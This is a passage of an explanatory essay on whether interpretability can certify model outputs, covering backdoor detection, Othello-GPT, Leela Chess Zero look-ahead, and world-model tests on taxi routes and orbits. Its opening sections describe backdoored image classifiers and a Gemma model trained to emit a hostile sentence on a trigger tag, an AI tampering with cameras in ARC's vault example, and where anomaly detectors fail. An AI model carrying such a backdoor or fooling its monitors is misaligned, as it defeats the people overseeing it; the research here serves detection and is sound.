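where g and g′ record how fast the losses on z and x change with each weight. H describes how sharply the loss on trusted inputs rises as the weights move, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ are constants that the researchers choose. The inverse gives most importance to directions in which the weights can move without harming the trusted answers. A backdoor that leaves normal accuracy intact should lie mostly in those directions, whereas normal inputs depend more on the others, so the covariance between them should be small. In a toy network of about 12,500 weights, the 208 most sensitive directions held 90% of the squared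 gradient for normal inputs. For inputs with a trigger, it took 1,605.

This argument applies to mechanisms that are largely separate from normal processing. It gives no reason to expect an alarm when the normal mechanism itself produces a wrong answer, because that answer depends on the same weights as the right ones.

In experiments on image classifiers with backdoors, the researchers' best detector that judged one input at a time averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of backdoor and data set, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier method. The measure runs from 0 to 1, and doing nothing scores 0.5. The researchers set each method's threshold at the value that gave it the highest score, which a user would not know in advance. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59 respectively.

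They also trained the language model Gemma 2 2B to reply with a fixed hostile sentence whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. Their method reached an AUROC of at least 0.999, while the Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.78 and 0.94 depending on the amount of training. With a subtler trigger, a biography implying that the user was a software engineer, the figures were 0.98 and 0.55. But every triggered reply was the same strange sentence, and the score depends on the loss for that reply, so it's unclear how much of the success came from detecting an unusual mechanism and how much from the unusual reply, which any user would notice.

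A test on quirky addition avoids this problem, since the model answers only "True" or "False" for both Alice and Bob. Given a trusted set of Alice's examples, the detector separated Bob's examples from Alice's perfectly (AUROC 1.0). But this version compared all the test inputs with one another as well as with the trusted set. The test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and there were only two names. The simpler detectors of 2025 also did well on some tasks, including addition, so the result doesn't show that the new method would succeed on sentiment or population.

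The method also detected some images unlike anything in the training data, though less consistently. For images fairly similar to those in the training set, CIFAR-10, its best AUROC was 0.865, while an existing method reached 0.906. Keenan and colleagues' method is also slow. On a single high-end processor, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, while detectors based on activations took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. They suggest running a faster detector first and using their method to confirm the inputs it flags.

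The trusted set can be small, but it must be largely free of an abnormal mechanism for a detector to recognise that mechanism as new. For one image backdoor, a version of the detector reached an AUROC of 0.988 with just 50 trusted images. When 5% of a larger trusted set contained the backdoor's trigger, the AUROC of the standard version fell from 0.984 to 0.931.

### Alarms about harmless mechanisms

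A detector may flag an output because the model reached it in a new but good way. In ARC's example, nobody tries to rob the vault in any of the trusted situations. Later a thief does try, and an AI system stops the theft with a clever defence. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never arose in the trusted set, so the detector may flag the defence as readily as it would flag tampering with the cameras.

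Mechanisms that are merely rare cause a milder version of the problem. ARC suggests allowing that a small share ε of the trusted behaviour may have bad causes. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour could then be the complete set of good ones, and the detector flags an input if any such set fails to explain it. If ε is 1%, a harmless mechanism responsible for 0.5% of the behaviour can always be left out, so the detector flags every input that depends on it. ARC considers this manageable if ε is small enough.

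For the more serious version, ARC's main hope is to use more than one sensor. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate. If the defence works, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is still there. A thief who takes it has to fake each reading separately. A detector could check whether the diamond's presence is still the common cause of both readings, regardless of what kept it there. ARC thought this plausible but set it aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work.

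Vaniver commented on Christiano's AI Alignment Forum post that important cases typically involve wanting to do things for unusual reasons. That seems right for novel inputs too, since people often want a model's help because a case differs from those they have already checked. A false alarm only leads to an extra check, but if most novel inputs trigger one, the detector saves hardly any work. Mallen and colleagues note a related difficulty. If a detector is built on easy questions, a threshold chosen on those questions may flag hard ones that the model answers truthfully, which the detector ought to pass.

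### Familiar mechanisms that give wrong answers

The opposite error is worse for someone relying on the output. A model can use exactly the mechanism it used on the trusted set and still be wrong, because the mechanism doesn't work for the new input. The adder that never carries does this on 27 + 45. Suppose the trusted set contains only sums whose units digits total 9 or less. The table compares the faulty adder with a correct one, using two perfectly accurate detectors:

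| Machine | Answer to 27 + 45 | Detector that records which operations run | Detector that records the total of the units digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adder that never carries | 62, wrong | Same operations as before, so it passes | 12, higher than any trusted total, so it is flagged |
| Correct adder | 72, right | First carry, so it is flagged | 12, higher than any trusted total, so it is flagged |

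The first detector compares mechanisms, as intended, but it accepts the wrong answer because that machine used a familiar mechanism and flags the right answer because the other machine used a new one. The second detector would protect the faulty adder's user, but it also flags a machine that is right, so its alarm shows only that the input lies outside the range studied. Even that protection depends on how the machine works internally. A machine that looked up the last digit of 7 + 5 directly would never represent the number 12, and its internal activity might look entirely ordinary.

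A larger trusted set could reveal the fault, because anyone including 27 + 45 in it would have to check the answer and see that it was wrong. But then ordinary testing would have found the fault.

The experiments with Alice and Bob contain the same error on a larger scale. They count all of Alice's answers as normal, including her mistakes, so a perfect detector would pass every one of those mistakes. In the 2023 study, Mallen and colleagues' detectors separated Alice from Bob almost perfectly on hard modular addition questions, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. Yet in Alice's contexts, a probe trained on the correct answers separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of only 0.60. The researchers say that measuring the models' own outputs gives similar results to using such probes. A user who relied on every answer that passed would have relied on answers little better than guesses.

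Sometimes the fault lies outside the model. The pneumonia model would process asthma the same way after a hospital began using it to choose treatments, so a detector would keep accepting its predictions.

We therefore still need to know where a mechanism is correct, even after checking that a new input uses it. If a detector works, a pass supports the claim that the model handled the new input as it handled the trusted ones, but the second and third premises of the argument for 31 + 26 still need separate evidence. A shopkeeper with a perfect detector would still have to look at the digits and know why they matter.

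## Does a model learn one algorithm for a whole domain? Evidence from board games

The adder that never carries follows the same procedure for every sum, so anyone who understands that procedure can predict its answers to sums nobody has tried. A trained network may not be so uniform. It might have learned a *world model*, an internal representation of the state and rules of whatever its data describe, and use it for every input. Or it might have learned a *bag of heuristics*, many separate rules that are each valid in some cases and whose contributions add up to the output. A person who understands one of these rules still knows little about inputs that the others handle.

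Board games are good for studying the difference because a short program can encode the rules exactly and check any output against them.

### A network that never sees the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which hold discs from the start. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

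Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with about 25 million parameters, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the earlier ones. The network received only the name of the square played on each move, with no board, rules or information about which squares were neighbours. The 20 million training games consisted of random legal moves, so the task was to predict legal moves rather than good ones.

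On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check that it had not memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%. The same board can arise from different openings, so the test used new move sequences but not always new boards.

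The researchers then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activations. Linear probes, the simplest kind, got more than 20% of squares wrong, not much better than they did on an untrained network. Slightly more complex probes got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

To test whether the network used this internal board, the researchers edited it. They chose a square and adjusted the activations until the probe classified its disc as the other colour. They then ran the rest of the network and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On 1,000 edited boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. This is strong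 evidence that the internal board affects the predictions, even on boards unlike any in training.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent ("mine" or "yours"), rather than whether it is black or white. This makes the board simpler to read, and linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" got up to 99.6% of squares right. Adding a single vector to the activations at each layer was enough to change a disc's owner, and led to only 0.10 errors per position. Earlier linear probes had failed because they looked for black and white, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

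Using a probe, a user could read the network's internal board for a new game and compare it with the real one, which a simple program can work out from the moves. Even at 99.6% accuracy per square, about 23% of boards would have at least one wrong square if errors were independent (1 − 0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 0.23). The network predicts illegal moves far less often than that, so most of these mismatches would be false alarms. Some would come from errors in the probe rather than in the network.

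Li and colleagues also used their edits to explain individual predictions. They changed each disc on the internal board in turn and recorded how much the probability of the predicted move fell. For the network trained on random games, the discs that mattered were almost always exactly the ones that made the move legal. Each explanation covers only one prediction, but an Othello player can check it against the rules, which is much harder with a list of influential earlier moves.

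### Boards that the network does not use

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained smaller versions of Othello-GPT. The smallest had one layer and one attention head, compared with eight layers of eight heads in the original. About 95% of its predictions were legal moves. A linear probe could read the board state from this small network about as well as from the first layer of the full network, where the probe got roughly 91% of squares right. But editing the small network's representation of the board did not change its predicted moves in the expected way, so the network did not use this information to predict moves. A version with four layers and one head did use its board representation.

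In the full network, probes are close to their most accurate in the last two layers, yet edits there had no effect on the prediction. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network has finished using the board representation by the middle layers. Someone monitoring the last layers could therefore see a correct board even though an earlier error had already determined the move.

The edits also became less effective as games went on. Nanda and colleagues found another sign that the network works differently near the end. They compared the earliest layer at which a probe could read the whole board correctly with the earliest at which all the top predictions were legal. From about move 30 of 60, the predictions sometimes became legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probe could read the board, and this became more common as the board filled up. It still happened when the probe had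 to get only 90% of the board right, or only the squares that the legal moves depended on.

One possible reason is that simpler cues work in the endgame. When few squares are empty and most of them are legal, the network may not need to know the colour of every disc. Yet editing the network's internal board in the second half of games still changed its predictions to match almost perfectly, with 0.112 errors per position compared with 1.988 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues edited the board at every layer, while Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time in 50 sample games, so the two results need not conflict. The network may run a shortcut alongside its usual method, or make a rough guess early and refine it later using the board.

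The edits reasonably support the premise that one known algorithm produces Othello-GPT's outputs in the middle of a game. In the endgame, a user would also need to know what the shortcut is, when it is wrong, and whether the model's representation of the board can override it.

### A thousand patterns

Because the network has an internal board, we can ask separately how it computes the board from the moves and how it computes the legal moves from the board. Each step could use a short general procedure or a large collection of rules. In 2024, a group of researchers examined individual neurons and attention heads to find out which.

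They found that the network uses a fairly uniform method to compute which squares are empty. A played square never becomes empty again, so attention heads only need to pass on which squares have appeared in the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues had found the same mechanism, and could read whether a square was empty with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention heads.

Tracking who owns each disc is harder, because a disc can change colour many times. The researchers found a neuron that follows a local rule. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the internal board towards showing B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is a sensible guess, since the opponent may have trapped the discs on B4 and C4 between A4 and D4. But the opponent may instead have trapped discs along another line, leaving B4 or C4 with its old owner. In those cases the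 rule was wrong, and the network needed more layers to reach the right answer.

In many games, the network's estimates for a square rose and fell from layer to layer in this way. We would expect this if the network adds up many rules that are usually but not always right. If each rule were right 90% of the time and the rules erred independently, a majority vote of three rules would be wrong 2.8% of the time, and a vote of nine about 0.09%. Real rules are unlikely to be independent, so many of them may fail in the same unusual positions.

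For the step from the board to the legal moves, the researchers counted 1,036 patterns that make a move legal. For example, a move in a corner is legal if a line from that corner starts with one to six opposing discs followed by one of the player's own. Three lines run from each corner, so each corner has 18 patterns. The total appears to include 76 patterns for the four centre squares, which are always occupied, so only 960 can apply in a game.

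The researchers then looked for neurons that fire when particular patterns are on the board. They measured the match with the *F1 score*,

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the neuron's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of the pattern's appearances on which the neuron fires. Suppose a pattern appears in 1,000 of 60,000 positions. A neuron that never fires would be right in 98.3% of positions, but its recall would be zero. A neuron that fires in 990 of the right positions and 10 wrong ones has a precision, recall and F1 score of 0.99.

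In layers 4, 5 and 6 alone (the eight layers are numbered 0 to 7), neurons that each respond to patterns for a single move matched 75.2% of all the patterns with F1 scores above 0.99. Including other neurons and lowering the F1 threshold to 0.9 raised coverage to 90.6%. If the unmatched patterns include the impossible ones for the centre squares, coverage of the possible patterns is higher still.

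Removing one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5% and barely changed the probabilities of other moves. In layer 7, removing a pattern neuron raised the probability of its move by an average of 15%. The researchers think that the layer 7 neurons lower the probability of moves that earlier layers have promoted too strongly, because the network has learned to give every legal move the same probability. They also found neurons that respond mainly to how many moves the players have made. Corners and edges are rarely legal early in a game, so the move number helps predict which moves are legal, though not perfectly.

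The researchers' best guess was that Othello-GPT is a bag of heuristics, though they could not rule out that it has also learned a single short algorithm. A bag of heuristics could explain why 0.01% of the model's top predictions are illegal, which amounts to an error in about one game in 170 if the errors are spread evenly. In rare positions, the wrong rules would outweigh the right ones, whereas a correct program would never make a mistake. The researchers left open whether the errors fall in positions that the rules handle badly, so the error rate is consistent with their explanation but doesn't confirm it.

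### When a list of rules is an algorithm

One reply is that a network carrying out a single short rule in parallel would also look like a collection of separate local checks. A normal program for finding legal moves uses a few nested loops to go through the empty squares and look along each line. A transformer with eight layers can't go through the squares one by one, so it has to check many at once. This would take hundreds of local checks, even though the program that specifies them is short.

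The architecture also rules out the most natural way to track the board, which is to update it after every move, as a person does. That takes up to 60 steps in a row, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers. Once it has calculated one board, too few layers remain to calculate the next board from it. A collection of partial rules may be close to the best such a network can do.

This reply shows that many local checks are compatible with one algorithm. But someone relying on the network needs to know whether each copy of a rule is correct, as well as what the rule is. In a program, the same few lines handle every square, so proving them correct covers the whole board. Othello-GPT uses different neurons for different squares, and training set each neuron's weights separately, so the check for one corner could be perfect while the check for another fails on long lines. A short description of what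 the neurons should compute would speed up the inspection, but someone would still have to compare each neuron with it.

Another reply is that even if the network uses a list of rules, people can certify a finite list one rule at a time. The rules of the second step are exact, unlike heuristics in the usual sense. For example, playing in an empty corner is always legal if the next square holds an opposing disc and the one after that holds the player's own. The 960 possible patterns together define legality exactly, so a network that checked all of them without error would have a correct, though long, algorithm.

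The first step is harder to certify. The rule about A4 is sometimes wrong, so other rules have to correct it. To certify the board for a class of positions, someone would have to show that the combined push towards the right owner of each disc always exceeds the push towards the wrong one. That requires knowing the strength of every contribution, including those from unexplained parts of the network.

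### Finding the rules automatically

Examining neurons by hand is slow, so Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they trained a small decision tree to predict its activity from the contents of the squares, the last move and the discs flipped by that move. A decision tree makes each prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, in this case at most four. The answers that lead to high activity can be rewritten as a rule, such as "this square is empty, the next is theirs and the one after is mine".

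In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing such neurons' activity with their trees' predictions left the network's accuracy high, while removing the neurons made it drop sharply. So the rules capture much of what these neurons contribute.

A more precise experiment tested whether the neurons for one pattern affect only that pattern. For each square, the researchers chose two patterns that make a move there legal. They removed the neurons for one and compared positions that contained it with positions that contained only the other. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the central block of 16:

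| Effect of removing the neurons | Positions with their pattern | Positions with the other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The neurons clearly contribute to the model's predictions for the patterns their rules describe. But in about two thirds of positions with the right pattern, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without these neurons. In some of those positions, the move may have been legal along a third line. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network also has other ways of making these predictions. They cite separate research that found disc-flipping circuits that don't follow local rules.

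The trees also can't fully express long patterns. A line of three opposing discs needs five conditions: an empty square, the three discs and one of the player's own discs at the end. A user could check the rules for the 913 neurons against the laws of Othello, which would be progress towards certifying the list. But more than half of the layer's neurons would remain unchecked, and even the trees that fit well leave some of the activity unexplained.

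### Similar boards in seven language models

These results come from one small architecture, and other models might have learned the game differently. Yuan and Søgaard (2025, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Llama 2. After training on all the synthetic games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Two next-move predictions should together be wrong less than 0.2% of the time, so a very low error rate on one task was a poor guide to the error rate on a closely related one.

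To compare what the models had learned, the researchers looked for a linear transformation that would map one model's final activations onto another's for the same games. For pairs of models trained on synthetic games, the average similarity after this mapping ranged from 74% to 93%. They regard this as stronger evidence that language models learn the layout of the board than the evidence from probes.

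Two limitations weaken this comparison as evidence of a shared algorithm. First, the models had trained on only 20,000 games, and 27% to 38% of their next moves were still illegal, so their activations could be similar without a reliable grasp of the rules. Second, the mapping compares the results of a calculation, not its steps. Yuan and Søgaard give researchers a reason to look for the same internal board in other models, but this similarity is not enough to certify a second model.

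### Looking ahead in chess

Othello-GPT only has to find legal moves. A network that plays to win might need a more general procedure, such as working out what will happen after each move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looks for such a procedure in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Like KataGo, Leela normally combines its network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers turned off the search and studied the network alone, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that has a separate set of activations for each square.

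They started with 900,000 chess puzzles that have a single winning move. They discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, because simple rules might be enough to solve them, and those that Leela itself got wrong. This left about 22,500. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. The researchers call these the first, second and third moves. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the first move should depend on information about the third.

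The main experiment used *activation patching*. The researchers made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker version. They then ran Leela on the original position, replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position, and measured the effect on the correct first move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of that first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, caused an average reduction of only 0.55.

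Two other results support this. One attention head often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Setting a single number in that head to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, even though the network has about 1.5 million such numbers. A probe also predicted the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

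Together, the three experiments are strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in these positions. But Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it does so everywhere, and only about one puzzle in 40 passed their filters. In 83% of the puzzles that passed, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The researchers also don't have a precise description of the procedure Leela uses, so nobody can yet check whether it is correct.

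The study could not have shown that looking ahead leads to good moves, because it included only puzzles that Leela had solved. Even if a user could tell that Leela was looking ahead in a new position, they wouldn't know whether it had judged the position correctly.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined longer sequences and found effects from the player's moves up to the seventh, though the seventh could be decoded only poorly with a probe. Leela also seems to compare alternatives. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines of play, disrupting the squares for one line often made the network switch to the other.

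The mechanism varied with the type of position. The attention head that carries information backwards was most important when the opponent captured on the square of the first move and the third move went elsewhere. When all three moves landed on the same square, two other heads mattered more. When each move landed on a different square, no single head had a strong effect. Some heads also behaved differently if checkmate was near. "Leela looks ahead" therefore describes several partly separate mechanisms, and evidence about one type of position may not apply to another. But Cruz found that Leela seems to handle the third, fifth and seventh moves in similar ways, so at least some of what it learned is general.

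Other networks also show evidence of planning. Jenner and colleagues mention recurrent networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, in which linear probes revealed signs of looking ahead. They also describe a small transformer that learned an understandable procedure for finding paths through trees. This procedure could be explained in more detail because the task is far simpler than chess.

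### Solutions that Leela finds and then rejects

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They passed the activations after each layer through the network's final move-choosing step to see which move Leela would have played if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but no longer did in the final output.

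The researchers used the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, and also required that Leela find the later moves if the first one was played for it. They found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles led to checkmate, and about half of those needed only two moves by the player.

A network whose top-ranked move changes from layer to layer might reach the solution by chance, so the researchers repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. They found all three signs of look-ahead, though interventions had somewhat smaller effects. In 97.0% of cases, the part of the network that estimates the chance of winning also gave a higher estimate for the position after the correct move.

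The forgotten solutions were mostly aggressive. About 87% involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles Leela played a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that late layers favour safe play, so they changed the activations to counteract that bias. Leela then found the right move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which is good evidence that the bias causes most of the failures. Removing it wouldn't necessarily make Leela play better overall, because safe moves are usually sensible. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, the full network was rated 2,268 and the version without the last layer was rated 1,670.

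For someone deciding whether to rely on a move, this is a more serious problem than an incomplete account of look-ahead. The procedure can run normally and reach the right answer, but the output can still be wrong because another part of the network overrides it. A detector that checked only whether Leela was looking ahead would pass all the forgotten puzzles. Comparing Leela's chosen move with its own estimates of the chance of winning would expose nearly all of them, and requires no knowledge of the mechanism. The usefulness of that check depends on how often it would also reject good moves, which Sandmann and colleagues' figure for the forgotten puzzles doesn't measure.

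## Does a readable world model hold up on new tasks? Evidence from street maps and orbits

Even when a probe can read the right state from a model's activations, such as the contents of an Othello board, the model's outputs may not agree with that state. A model could represent a taxi's location correctly and still send it down a street that doesn't exist, or do well on one task and badly on another that depends on the same map. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced tests that use only a model's outputs to check whether they are consistent with a single underlying world.

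### A street with four junctions

Suppose junctions A, B, C and D lie in a row from west to east along a two-way street. A taxi starts at A, and each move takes it one junction east or west:

| Junction | East leads to | West leads to |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | not allowed |
| B | C | A |
| C | D | B |
| D | not allowed | C |

This map is a *deterministic finite automaton*. It has a finite set of states (the junctions), a finite list of moves, a starting state, and a rule that gives exactly one next state for each allowed move. Othello is one too, with a state for each possible position.

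Researchers often test a model by checking whether its top choice for the next move is legal. But B and C allow the same next moves, so a model that confuses them can pass. If the street had 1,000 junctions, a model that chose east or west at random would always make a legal move at 998 of them without keeping track of the taxi. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the whole map if it is exactly right about which moves are legal after every possible route, but this example shows that a model that is only nearly right may have learned very little of the map.

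The *compression test* compares two routes that end in the same place. "East" and "east, west, east" both end at B, so the same continuations must be allowed after both. If a model allows "east, east" after the short route but not after the long one, it is treating one junction as two.

Their *distinction test* compares routes that end in different places. "East" ends at B and "east, east" ends at C. One more move can't distinguish the two junctions, but two can, because another "east, east" is legal from B but runs off the end of the street from C. The test uses all the minimal continuations, which are legal from one junction and become illegal from the other only at the last move. Recall is the share of these that the model allows after the first route and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the differences in the model's outputs after the two routes that match real differences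 between the junctions. A model that treats B and C as the same place has a recall of zero.

Language models give every move some probability, so the researchers counted a move as allowed if its probability was above 1%. They couldn't try every continuation, so for the compression test they drew 30 from the model after one route. The pair of routes failed this strict test if even one move in any of those continuations fell below 1% after the other route.

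### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues built a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and took the start and end points of real taxi rides. They trained three transformers on routes between these points, written as lists of compass directions. One learned from shortest paths, one from shortest paths with simulated traffic, and one from random walks. The models received an origin, a destination and the turns so far, but no map.

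On new pairs of origin and destination, 96% to 99% of the routes they produced were valid. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time. The new tests gave a very different picture:

| | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top choice of next turn is legal | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Probe reads the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
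| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0% | 0% | 74% |

To create a detour, the researchers replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination in time, so anyone with a map would still have arrived. The shortest-path model's training routes averaged slightly under 40 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would put at least one in about a third of rides. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to ruin a ride. A probe could read the current location from this model 91% of the time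 on ordinary routes, but that accuracy did not predict how the model would handle detours.

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a new street only when a route made an illegal turn. For the random-walk model, the resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could only be flyovers. To check whether random errors could explain this, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random.

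### Championship games, random games and logic puzzles

Two versions of Othello-GPT scored very differently on the same tests. The version trained on random legal games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures, while the version trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for distinction recall. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the random-game version still completed 97% of games without an illegal move, compared with 5% for the championship version. A model can therefore score nearly perfectly on these tests, and the random-game version's scores fit the earlier evidence that it uses an internal board.

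Random sequences visit many states that efficient drivers and skilled players avoid. They also make the rules easier to learn, because training only on good moves gives a model little information for distinguishing illegal moves from bad ones. Some of the low scores are therefore weaker evidence of a faulty map. A model trained on shortest paths may give a legal but wasteful turn less than 1% probability, and the tests then count that turn as forbidden. The detour results don't have this problem, because the models produced invalid routes.

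Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. Each clue, such as "A is in seat 1", rules out some arrangements, and the state is the set of arrangements still possible. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed all the seats. But its compression score was 0.21, because it often accepted a further clue after one set of clues and rejected it after an equivalent set. The eight models tested scored between 0.08 and 0.53. They date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The taxi experiment showed the same kind of gap between solving a task and keeping track of its state.

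### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Unlike a map of one city, a physical law applies to many different problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts orbits has learned the law behind them. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. Its predictions in new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. For predictions one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had repeated the last position.

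Newton's law gives the force between a sun of mass m₁ and a planet of mass m₂ at distance r:

F = G · m₁m₂ / r².

The researchers trained the model further to output this force, giving it the true value at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They repeated the experiment on thousands of simulated systems and applied *symbolic regression*, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the model's predictions. Five samples produced five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the predictions of a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

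That comparison favours the simple method because a small planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the transformer could not have worked out the mass from positions. The researchers partly allowed for this by including the true force at two points of each test orbit in the training data. Two other results avoid the problem more fully. In the solar system test, they rescaled each planet's forces so that its mass made no difference. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, which do affect the motion, and the formula was still wrong (F ∝ m₁/eʳ).

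### Ellipses instead of forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way the model received positions. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones, so the model had to learn which were close together. It learned this only roughly. The best linear estimate of a coordinate from the symbols accounted for 86% of its variation, although the model may have stored positions more accurately in a nonlinear form.

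Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions a model could use. With Newton's law, two are enough:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM · r(t)/|r(t)|³ · Δt²,

where r is now the planet's position relative to the sun, M is the sun's mass and Δt is a short time step. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. When a model could use only two positions, linear probes read the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect) and the shape of the orbit less well (about 0.9). When it could use 100 positions, the results reversed, with about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the shape.

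The models given more positions apparently fitted an ellipse to the past orbit and continued along it, as Johannes Kepler might have done before Newton. They also made better predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So a model that fails a test for Newton's law may still have learned a correct algorithm for a narrower task. Fitting an ellipse works for planets that orbit one sun and don't disturb each other, but it would fail for three stars of similar mass, whose paths generally aren't ellipses.

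This account of the 2025 result is plausible but not demonstrated. Liu and colleagues studied new models in a simpler setting, and they probed the activations without editing them, so they didn't show that the models use the quantities the probes found. They only speculate that a model with Newton's law would do better on unfamiliar orbits.

### The inductive bias probe

The force experiment tests one quantity. For a more general test, Vafa and colleagues used the fact that a few examples can always be extended in many ways. A learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to prefer some of these ways over others. Their *inductive bias probe* measures whether a model's preferences follow the states of a given world. Despite the name, it doesn't read the model's activations. It has four steps:

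1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train a copy of the model on 100 inputs with these labels.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new labels, 100 times in all.

Suppose junction B gets the label 1, and the copy learns this from the route "east". If the model works with junctions, the copy should also predict 1 for "east, west, east". If the model groups B with C because they allow the same turns, the copy may wrongly carry the label over to C. Two scores measure this:

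R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

The researchers rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. For orbits, where the states are continuous, they made a similar comparison with a method that knew the true state. The orbit model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

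They also tested a street much like the one above, with five positions and an extra move, staying put. All five types of network made legal moves 100% of the time, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB. In Othello, it scored 0.70 and 0.62.

Further tests suggested that the networks had instead kept enough of the board to predict legal moves, which is what they learned to do. All five types were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. A network like this may not have kept enough of the board for a task such as counting discs.

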